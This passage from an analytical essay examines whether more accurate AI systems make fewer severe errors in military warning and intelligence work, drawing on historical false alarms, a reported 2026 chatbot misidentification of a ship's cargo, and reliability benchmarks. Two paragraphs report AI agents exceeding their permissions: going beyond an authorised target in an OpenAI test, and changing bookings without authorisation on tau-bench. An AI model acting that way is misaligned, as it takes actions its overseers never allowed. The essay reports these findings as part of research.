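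The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering many types from around the world and not reflecting what Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused more on generic threats than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

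The identification signals had already performed poorly in many exercises, according to *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board was puzzled that nobody had produced a robust fix. It also criticised how crews used Patriot. The system operated largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust it. That approach might make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, so nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

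### 2026: a chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The public account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNN's Lillis and Cohen. Schuler (2026) summarises it in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. According to the sources, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. They said the chatbot combined open-source information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

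Armed personnel were preparing to board, according to two of the sources, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence. One source said the report was "entirely false" and that the episode "almost started a war".

That last remark is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Nobody has publicly said which chatbot it was or how it reached its answer. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and no official account seems to have followed.

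We don't know which tool was used, so we can't say whether routine testing would have caught the error. Testers could give a chatbot manifests for which they know the true cargo and count its mistakes, but they are less likely to have tried this particular mixture of shipping data and intercepts. CNN also reported that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output, so nobody may have tested this use.

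### How an error gets past the checks

A more accurate classifier could have prevented three of these errors, which supports the optimistic view. The Soviet satellites classified sunlight as rocket exhaust, Patriot classified aircraft as missiles, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. But better recognition would not have helped in the NORAD or Vincennes cases, because NORAD's computers displayed the data they received and the Vincennes tracked the airliner correctly.

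GAO thought that NORAD could prevent a repeat of the test-data leak and the faulty chip, but that some erroneous signs of a launch could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In March 1980, for example, Soviet forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one initially appeared to be on a path that could hit the United States. In 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and signaled a missile attack.

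In the cases that ended well, someone consulted evidence that did not depend on the faulty part. NORAD checked radars and satellites that had no connection to the test software. In 2026, officials went back to the underlying intelligence. People who saw only the finished report may have had little reason to doubt it, since it looked like any other intelligence product. Petrov's case fits this pattern less well, because the lack of radar confirmation proved little so soon after a launch, and he relied largely on his own idea of how a war would begin.

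Time also mattered. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and they could not easily get a second opinion because the battery lacked some of its communications equipment. Boarding a ship takes much longer to arrange than firing a missile, so officials probably had time to look again. If the target had been about to escape, the same mistake might not have been caught.

### Proof that safeguards work, or luck

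American officials treated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as evidence that their safeguards worked. Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but assured him that "human safeguards" left no chance of irretrievable action. Edmund Muskie, the secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador that false signals created no danger of war because people assessed them before any response. On this view, a warning system should be sensitive, and it is working as designed when officers investigate an alarm and dismiss it.

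In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, and that officials avoided this conclusion by blaming a cheap chip or a person who used the wrong tape. The same errors could have been much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also worried that once American war plans included launching missiles before an incoming attack landed, officers could no longer wait for the first explosions to confirm a warning.

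The precautions themselves could have been dangerous. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, raise their own alert in response and start a chain reaction. A defence official would not rule this out. During the June 3 alarm, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after officers had established that the warning was false, and it stayed up for several hours. A Soviet observer would have had no obvious way of knowing that the warning behind the flight had been found false.

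Both sides are partly right, because every near miss involves at least one check that worked and usually others that failed. Suppose that an error has to pass three independent checks, and that each stops nine errors in ten. Of 1,000 errors, the first check stops 900, the second 90 and the third nine, and one gets through. If an armed force recorded all of these and found that the last check stopped nearly as many errors as the earlier ones, it would know that the earlier checks were weak or tended to miss the same errors. The error in the ship incident was apparently stopped late, but there is no public count of errors stopped earlier to compare it with.

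The absence of a nuclear war since 1979 also does not prove that the risk of an accidental one is low. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 62 per cent chance of getting through 47 years without an accidental nuclear war.

The old safeguards, even if they were good, may not work for systems that use AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that earlier safety reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that human judgement stays central. It is unclear how much control people have if they rely on AI-written assessments, or if events move too fast for them to do anything else. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's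 judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article also reports a warning that AI may discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" that helps them spot rare exceptions. Petrov's decision is a clear example of how such a feeling can help.

### The cases nobody counts

An inquiry into an error can show how it happened, but not how often such errors happen. Estimating that rate requires counting both the errors and the cases in which an error could have occurred but did not.

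The count of errors is unreliable. For the same period, GAO listed five threat assessment conferences, at which senior officers consider a possible attack, while Hart and Goldwater counted four. The public did not learn of another false alert, in May 1980, until the National Security Archive posted the documents in 2012. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years, and Blair wrote that failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* also reported to Congress that false events had not stopped. The public knows about the incident with the Chinese ship only because several people talked to CNN, so there may well be similar incidents that have not become public.

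Cases that went right are even harder to find. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas, reports that the US military used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict. If analysts had used chatbots for 100 intelligence reports, one badly wrong report would be alarming, whereas one in 100,000 would be a remarkably good record, although a reader would also want to know how many less dramatic errors went unnoticed. The published accounts are consistent with either rate.

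The Patriot record is unusual in having some of these figures, and they show that the error rate depends heavily on what counts as a case. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one for every 20,000. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the 60 or so deployed batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the rate around one in a million or lower. But the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of the eleven targets in these engagements, or 18 per cent, were friendly. An air commander planning sorties needs the rate per sortie, while a Patriot officer about to fire should pay more attention to the share of engaged targets that were friendly.

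Hart and Goldwater's count of routine conferences is another partial exception, but it covers people using 1979 technology in peacetime, so it cannot show how often a machine-learning system would err in a crisis.

### Whether people would do better

People also make rare, severe errors, so it is fair to ask whether a military makes fewer of them with AI than without it. The Vincennes shootdown is a strong example in AI's favor. The ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude and identification code, and if it had warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing, 290 people might have lived. Software isn't affected by the stress of a gun battle, but it can still fail on the kind of case that Petrov got right, and nobody knows how another officer would have decided that night.

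Trading examples does not show whether people make fewer errors with AI or without it. A fair comparison needs error rates for both groups on cases of similar difficulty. The records give neither rate, and the cases differ. Officers may turn to AI when there is too much data or too little time for people to manage alone, in which case those using it would make more errors even if it helped them. Or they may keep it away from the most sensitive decisions, which would make it look safer than it is.

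It can also be hard to tell whose error it was. Schuler's summary of the ship episode attributes the misidentified cargo to the chatbot, while the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the chatbot gave a wrong answer and the analyst put it into a report. Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) stresses that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout.

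The same difficulty arises in a deadlier case from the same war, in which an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Many critics blamed AI, but the sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. Air Force Times recounts a CNN report on preliminary findings, which indicated that the military had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. That sounds like a human failure to update a file, but software had also generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. It was still unclear whether anyone had verified the coordinates for the school strike.

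Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If AI lets a small staff propose more targets than it can check, an investigator may trace each bad strike to a human mistake, even though there would have been fewer strikes, and perhaps fewer mistakes, without the software. But if the software catches outdated entries that tired analysts would have missed, removing it would make things worse. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give the same cases to teams with and without AI, under the same time pressure, and count severe errors separately.

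## Whether severe errors shrink as models become more accurate

Without such a trial, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that give language models the same tasks several times and record how often and how badly the models fail. The tasks include airline refunds, school maths and factual questions, so the results don't apply directly to decisions in a command post, but they do bear on the general claim that severe errors become rarer when ordinary ones do.

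Researchers repeat the tasks because a language model can respond to the same prompt differently each time. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time might fail on the same fifth of the tasks in every run, or it might fail on each task one time in five. A single run would produce about the same score in both cases. In the first case, users could learn which tasks to do themselves. In the second, the model could fail on any task, but asking again would often expose the error.

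### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each task from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. GAIA has 165 tasks involving web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

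Their overall reliability score is the average of three parts. Consistency is how similar the five runs are in outcome, in the actions the agent takes and in cost. Robustness is the share of its accuracy an agent keeps when the researchers rephrase the instructions, change data formats or inject faults such as a failed login. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results by squaring the gap between them, so an agent that is wrong loses 0.81 of a point if it was 90 per cent confident and 0.36 if it was 60 per cent confident. The researchers leave safety out of this average and treat any decline in it as a separate, hard limit.

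Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks that they had solved in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a problem. Most agents coped well with injected faults, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Two officers who phrase the same question differently might therefore get different answers.

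This result supports the critics less than it seems to, because a reliability score can stay flat while the number of errors falls sharply. The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as an agent that succeeds in all five. If the failing agent's successor succeeds in four runs out of five, the score falls to 0.36, although the successor makes 80 per cent fewer errors. This is by design, since the researchers wanted measures that do not depend on accuracy.

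Tests of newer models also found a lot of variation between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeating 50 tasks changed the result on 18 per cent of them for a model labelled GPT-Sol and on 46 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet. The changes for better and worse nearly cancelled out, so they barely affected the average score. In a set of 87 tasks, 24 passed at least once but only 12 passed every time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the model, its budget and the information it received on four tasks. In 42 per cent of cases, the same configuration completed the task in some runs but not in others. This figure ranged from 18 to 72 per cent depending on the task.

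A different measure supports the optimistic view. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how often models succeed across repeated runs on tasks within their reach. Newer models succeeded more often on every benchmark except HealthBench, a medical one. In cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and command-line work, the improvement was greatest on the harder tasks. Because this measure rises whenever errors on those tasks fall, it is more relevant to danger than a consistency score.

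For escalation, the worst run may matter more than the typical one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a task in which the contents of web pages change while an agent collects records from them. GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model missed a third of the records despite perfect scores on several simpler tasks, while the newer Claude Fable 5 missed none. On a harder task that mixed several kinds of fault, Fable 5 never had a perfect run, but its worst run scored 0.82 out of 1, close to its average of 0.87. Other models with a similar average had some perfect runs but scored far below it on others.

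### The share of severe errors and their number

None of the scores described so far reflects how bad an error is. People who do grade errors by severity can easily confuse the share of errors that are severe with the number of severe errors, and expected harm depends on the number. Suppose a new model makes 100 errors where the old one made 1,000, and severe errors fall from 50 to 10. There are 80 per cent fewer severe errors, even though their share of all errors has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent.

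*ERRORQUAKE* tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 10,000 factual questions. Other language models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented, such as a court case that never happened). For each model, the study estimated a slope, which measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. A slope of 1 means that errors one grade worse are a tenth as common, and a slope of 0.6 means that they are about a quarter as common. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger ones tended to have lower slopes, meaning that a larger share of their errors were severe. The rank correlation between size and slope was −0.56 with the language models' grades and −0.86 with human grades for 11 of the models, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a lower slope.

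This is weak evidence that larger models make worse mistakes. After controlling for overall error rate, the correlation with the language models' grades weakens to −0.20, which could easily be chance. The correlation also depends on where the fit starts. The original fit mostly used errors near the severe end, and when it starts at grade 0.5 or 1.5 for every model, the correlation reverses to about +0.8. Larger models' errors were therefore milder across the whole range, and the very worst errors made up a larger share only among those that were already severe.

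The counts look better still for larger models. The study's results for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 are an example, with "severe" meaning grade 3 or above:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Answers with any error | Severe errors per million answers | Share of errors that are severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 39% | 62,742 | 16% |
| 12 | 63% | 8,509 | 1.3% |
| 27 | 63% | 5,801 | 0.9% |

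The largest of the three models made more errors than the smallest but fewer than a tenth as many severe ones. Accuracy was a poor guide to severe errors here, as the critics would expect, but it made the largest model look more dangerous than it was.

These numbers may be unreliable. In a pilot check, the automated judges gave a severe grade to about five times as many answers as a human expert did. Two judges were supposed to grade each answer, but the second often failed on the small models' answers, so the comparison between sizes may not be fair. The table is also based on about 4,000 questions per model, so a single answer adds about 250 to the count per million. Several of the study's figures for the worst grade come from one answer or none.

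The two models in the study's leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, have the same error rate and very different slopes (0.66 and 1.12), yet both produce about 4,260 severe errors per million answers. In a direct comparison of counts, however, 58 pairs of models had similar accuracy but significantly different numbers of severe errors, so accuracy alone still does not determine how many severe errors a model makes.

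A less prominent experiment in the study, which matters more for early warning, used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions put the models in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.44. But they came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only four of the 21 models, and were too low for the other 17. Estimates of a system's errors in a crisis may also be too low if they are based on its errors in peacetime.

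*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) raises a similar confusion between relative and absolute change. Eleven models from three families wrote long factual answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. On one benchmark, the share of unsupported claims from the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 63 per cent at the start of an answer to roughly 72 per cent at the end, a relative increase of about a seventh. For the largest Qwen3 model, it rose from 11 to roughly 28 per cent, a relative increase of about 150 per cent. The larger model deteriorated much faster, but a smaller share of its claims was unsupported even at the end. Over whole answers, 37 per cent of the smallest model's claims were supported, compared with 75 per cent of the largest model's. Support also rose with size on the other two benchmarks, although the largest model did slightly worse there than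 the second largest.

The tendency for one error to lead to another does increase with model size. An unsupported claim made the next claim 8 per cent more likely to be unsupported in the smallest Qwen3 model, and 71 per cent more likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. In a long intelligence report, an early mistake about a ship's cargo might be followed by several invented details that seem to confirm it. The experiment covered only answers from memory, without a separate reasoning step, so the result may not apply to reports that a model writes from documents it is given.

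The clearest improvement is in rule-breaking. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were much less likely than older ones to break τ-bench's rules, for instance by changing a booking without authorisation or skipping an identity check. Each company's most capable model was also its most compliant. Most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common kind. A language model did the grading here too.

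A newer result also shows a serious kind of error becoming much less common in a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra could still be above zero. In a test with 100 cases, for example, a model that oversteps 1 per cent of the time would have a 37 per cent chance of never doing so.

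### Confidence as a warning sign

Rare errors would be easier to manage if a model's confidence fell just before it made one. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. Calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it declined in some of the newest models.

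To measure discrimination, the researchers compared every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to its errors would score about 50 per cent. Better discrimination helps officers catch more errors when they can't check every report. Suppose ten of 100 reports are wrong and officers have time to check ten. Checking ten at random would catch one error on average, while checking the ten with the lowest confidence would catch all ten errors if discrimination were perfect.

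Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the tests. When the researchers removed τ-bench's faulty tasks, calibration scores went up, because some agents had been confident and right where the answer key was wrong.

Instead of asking a model how confident it is, developers can sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning. Chakrabarti found that disagreement was about 30 per cent weaker as a warning sign for an unsupported claim that directly followed another than for the first in a series. Once an answer includes a false premise, the model can be quite consistent about what follows from it, so checking for disagreement works less well on the later claims, which were almost four times as numerous.

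### Failures that return to the same input

The experiments so far mostly concern errors that happen several times in a hundred. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for much rarer ones. Engineers call 99.9 per cent reliability "three nines" and 99.999 per cent "five nines". Over a million questions, three nines allows 1,000 failures and five nines allows ten, a hundredfold difference. (The paper calls this gap an order of magnitude, which would be only tenfold, although it gives the same two figures.)

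The researchers made nine templates from school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. They had three small models answer each question many times and took each model's most common answer. On a template about fish, all three were more than 99.9 per cent accurate. Per million questions, gpt-oss-20b failed 254 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 328 times and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 614 times, so the worst failed 2.4 times as often as the best. All three would probably have got a perfect score on an ordinary test with a few hundred questions.

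The failures were concentrated on particular input values. In a problem about a juggler, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a coffee recipe, 86 per cent of Qwen's failures came when the recipe called for 1 cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted the cup into 16 teaspoons. Gemini had trouble with 35 × 43, and 81 per cent of its failures on that template involved the number 35.

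Asking the same model again does little to protect against this. Taking the most common of many answers removed the random slips, but the remaining errors were even more concentrated on a few inputs, where 16 attempts could agree on the same wrong number.

When errors cluster, the overall error rate also depends heavily on how often each input appears. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 cases, and 82 per cent of the failures involve a single input out of 20 equally common ones. The system then fails on about 1.6 per cent of cases with that input and on about one in 5,000 of the rest. If a crisis made that input appear in half of all cases, the overall error rate would rise to about eight in 1,000, with no change in the software.

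But developers can fix an error that keeps returning. Kim and colleagues suggest training a model on the inputs that cause trouble, or adding a safeguard for them. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, are similarly hopeful about systems with a narrow job. They cite a coding test on which two types of error made up 86 per cent of the failures of 14 models. However, developers must first find the inputs that cause the errors. Kim and colleagues could check every version of a maths problem against a known answer, but nobody has a list of every possible crisis. Their method also works less well when errors are more spread out, as they were on a template where Gemini failed 2.6 per cent of the time.

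Failures also cluster on particular tasks when the work is longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Developers usually move to a harder benchmark once models score close to 100 per cent on an old one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues for keeping the old ones, because agents with identical accuracy can still differ in consistency and in how well their confidence predicts success.

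### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model should complete with a given probability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50 per cent chance of success but only 25 minutes for 80 per cent. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same.

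If that is right, it strongly supports the optimists, because errors on any given task would keep getting rarer. METR models the odds of failure as (t ÷ h)^β, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is how sharply success declines with length. Based on GPT-5's two figures, β is about 0.8, so each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failing a given task by about 1.8. Going from one failure in 100 to one in a million would take about 16 doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a pace of one doubling every four months for the original chart. At that pace, 16 doublings would take between five and six years.

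Nobody knows whether the curve holds at very high success rates. For GPT-5, it puts the 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute. For one failure in a million, the horizon would be a task that takes a person a third of a millisecond, and no such task exists. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

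Models also sometimes fail very easy tasks, on which the standard curve predicts almost no failures. In a note on noise in its estimates, METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR also tried a curve that caps every model's success rate at 99.5 per cent, loosely inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Under this curve, the error rate never falls below one in 200, however long the horizon gets, whereas under the standard curve it eventually approaches zero. The two curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well, so the data cannot yet show which is more accurate.

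The horizons are also uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely moved. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

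This noise makes one recent development hard to interpret. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, points out that the 50 per cent horizon has begun to grow faster than the 80 per cent one, after the two had long moved together. The critics would expect this if models were gaining capability faster than dependability. But the post also gives measurement noise as a possible explanation, and the METR note shows that other reasonable curves lower the 50 per cent horizon and raise the 80 per cent one, which would close much of the gap.

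*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker where success depends on judgment. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful. Deciding whether a missile launcher is moving for an exercise or an attack also takes judgment, and there may be no way to check the answer until it is too late.

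### From one in a hundred to one in a million

The number of runs limits how rare an error these tests can detect. On τ-bench, five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs for each model. An error with a one-in-100 chance of occurring in each run would have a 73 per cent chance of appearing at least once, while a one-in-1,000 error would have a 12 per cent chance. GAIA's 825 runs would almost certainly expose the one-in-100 error and would have a slightly better than even chance of exposing the one-in-1,000 error. An error that happens once in a million runs would have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in GAIA's runs.

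At error rates of around one in 100, the evidence favors the optimists' view that severe errors become rarer as models become more accurate. Newer and larger models mostly make fewer errors, and in studies that count severe errors separately, those have usually fallen too. The critics are right that accuracy does not show how far severe errors have fallen, or whether the remaining ones are concentrated on the inputs that matter most.

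There is much less evidence on rarer errors. Kim and colleagues measured failure rates down to about one in 10,000. Where a model never failed on a template, they could conclude only that its true failure rate was probably below five in a million. That is close to the range that matters for early warning, but it applies to small models doing school arithmetic. They also cite a result for a larger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which broke no rules in 99.9441 per cent of cases on OpenAI's internal safety tests, a rate of 559 violations per million cases.

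The imaginary early-warning system observes 10,000 harmless events a year. With an error rate of one in 100, it would raise 100 false alarms a year. With a rate of one in a million, it would raise one a century. A test with 825 runs would almost certainly find errors in the first system, but it would probably give the second a perfect score, and would probably do the same for a system that raised one false alarm a year.

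## Why a new crisis differs from the cases a system was tested on

A test measures the error rate only for the kinds of cases it contains, even if it has millions of runs. A system that would raise one false alarm a century on peacetime radar tracks could raise one a week in a crisis, if the crisis brings tracks unlike those in the test. Researchers have studied this kind of change, called distribution shift, for years, mostly with photographs, medical scans and text, and their results give some support to both sides.

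### Three kinds of shift

Sometimes the inputs are unlike the training data, which researchers call covariate shift. Suppose a system learned to find mobile missile launchers from satellite images taken only in summer. In winter, the same launchers stand in snow under white netting. They are still launchers, but no training image looked like this.

Sometimes the inputs look the same, but the events behind them become more or less common. Suppose that convoys with extra fuel trucks are ten times as common when an army is preparing an attack as when it is holding an exercise. If one deployment in 100 in the training data was preparation for an attack, a well-calibrated system that detects such a convoy should put the chance of an attack at 9 per cent. If the share rises to one in three during a crisis, the right figure is 83 per cent, but software that learned the old frequencies will still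 report 9 per cent. The Patriot crews in Iraq had a related problem, since they operated in a way suited to a much heavier missile attack than they faced.

The same signal can also come to mean something different, a change called concept shift. *Help Wanted*, an essay by Carol Kuntz for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of a highly accurate program that learned to identify enemy tanks from data on Russian ones. The program becomes dangerous in an operation where a member of the American coalition uses Russian tanks.

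These problems need different solutions. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can correct for them with arithmetic, while new inputs require new examples. When the meaning has changed, more of the old data only reinforces the wrong answer. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates the difference with a program that guesses gender from photographs. When everyone in the test photographs had grey hair instead of black, its predictions became less confident. When the test photographs reversed the link between hair colour and gender, its predictions reversed.

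### Why a crisis brings all three

Developers have few real crises to learn from, and the recorded near misses involved different sensors, weapons and governments. Simulated crises can add examples, but whoever writes them has to guess how the other side would behave.

Forces on alert also behave unusually. During the false alarm of June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off. A system trained on peacetime images of air bases would have few examples of such activity, and most would come from exercises. In a real crisis, the same activity could mean that the other side is about to attack or that it fears an attack.

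In a crisis, each side reacts to the other. Suppose one country's software classifies launchers leaving their garages as preparation for an attack, and its government raises the alert level. The other government notices and moves more launchers out of their garages to protect them. The software counts these movements as further evidence that an attack is being prepared, although its own output helped cause them. An opponent may also try to mislead the software.

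Pfaff (2026) points out in *From Reliability to Fit* that validation shows a system is accurate under the conditions its developers expect, and that first contact with an enemy changes those conditions. He adds that soldiers can in principle check whether a vehicle is what the software identified, but nobody can know in advance whether an assessment of enemy intent is true. This makes it hard even to collect correct answers for a test.

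### When accuracy carries over

Accuracy on familiar cases is still useful. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, stretching both axes so that differences near 100 per cent took up more room. On these axes, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many kinds of shift. Models generally scored lower on the shifted data, but those that did better on familiar data still did better than the others.

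In one test close to military work, they trained 162 models on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, and scored each by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. Accuracy on familiar images accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in these scores. This is especially encouraging because the scores would show a failure in any one region, which an average might not.

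The slope of the line determines how much of an improvement carries over to shifted cases. In a simulation in the paper, the slope was 0.7 on the stretched scale. On that line, a system that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent on familiar cases also improves from about 94.8 to 98.5 per cent on shifted ones. Its errors fall tenfold on familiar cases and a little more than threefold on shifted ones. That is a smaller improvement than System B's owners saw, but still a real gain in safety.

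The pattern had exceptions. One test used tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed nothing to the training data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss, to 95 per cent on slides from the new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Adding random noise to ordinary photographs also weakened the pattern.

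### Equal on the test, unequal afterwards

Two systems can get the same score even if they have learned different rules. One might recognise launchers by their shape and another by the tracks they leave in mud. If both rules fit the training images equally well, training does not favour the better one, and the difference shows only when the ground freezes and the launchers stop leaving tracks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

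In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on pixelated ones. The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two models with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. A confidence level that officers had learned to trust in peacetime could therefore become misleading after a change of sensor.

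A good average can also hide a group of cases on which a model does badly, a problem known as hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They measured how often it gave an X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than one without. The overall figure was 87 per cent, but it was 94 per cent for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 77 for those without. The drain is the usual treatment, so the model did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem and worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

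The overall figure looked good because about 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains. A warning system could have a similar weakness if most of its training images of launchers came from sites that analysts were already watching.

### What newer models change

These studies are at least five years old, and today's models are trained on far more data. Newer evidence qualifies both the hopeful and the worrying results.

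*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* presents the main challenge to the straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system. Overall, models that were more accurate on familiar images did better on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.86. But on 55,000 of the new images, more than three quarters of the total, those models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60. The positive trend in the remaining images was strong enough to hide this.

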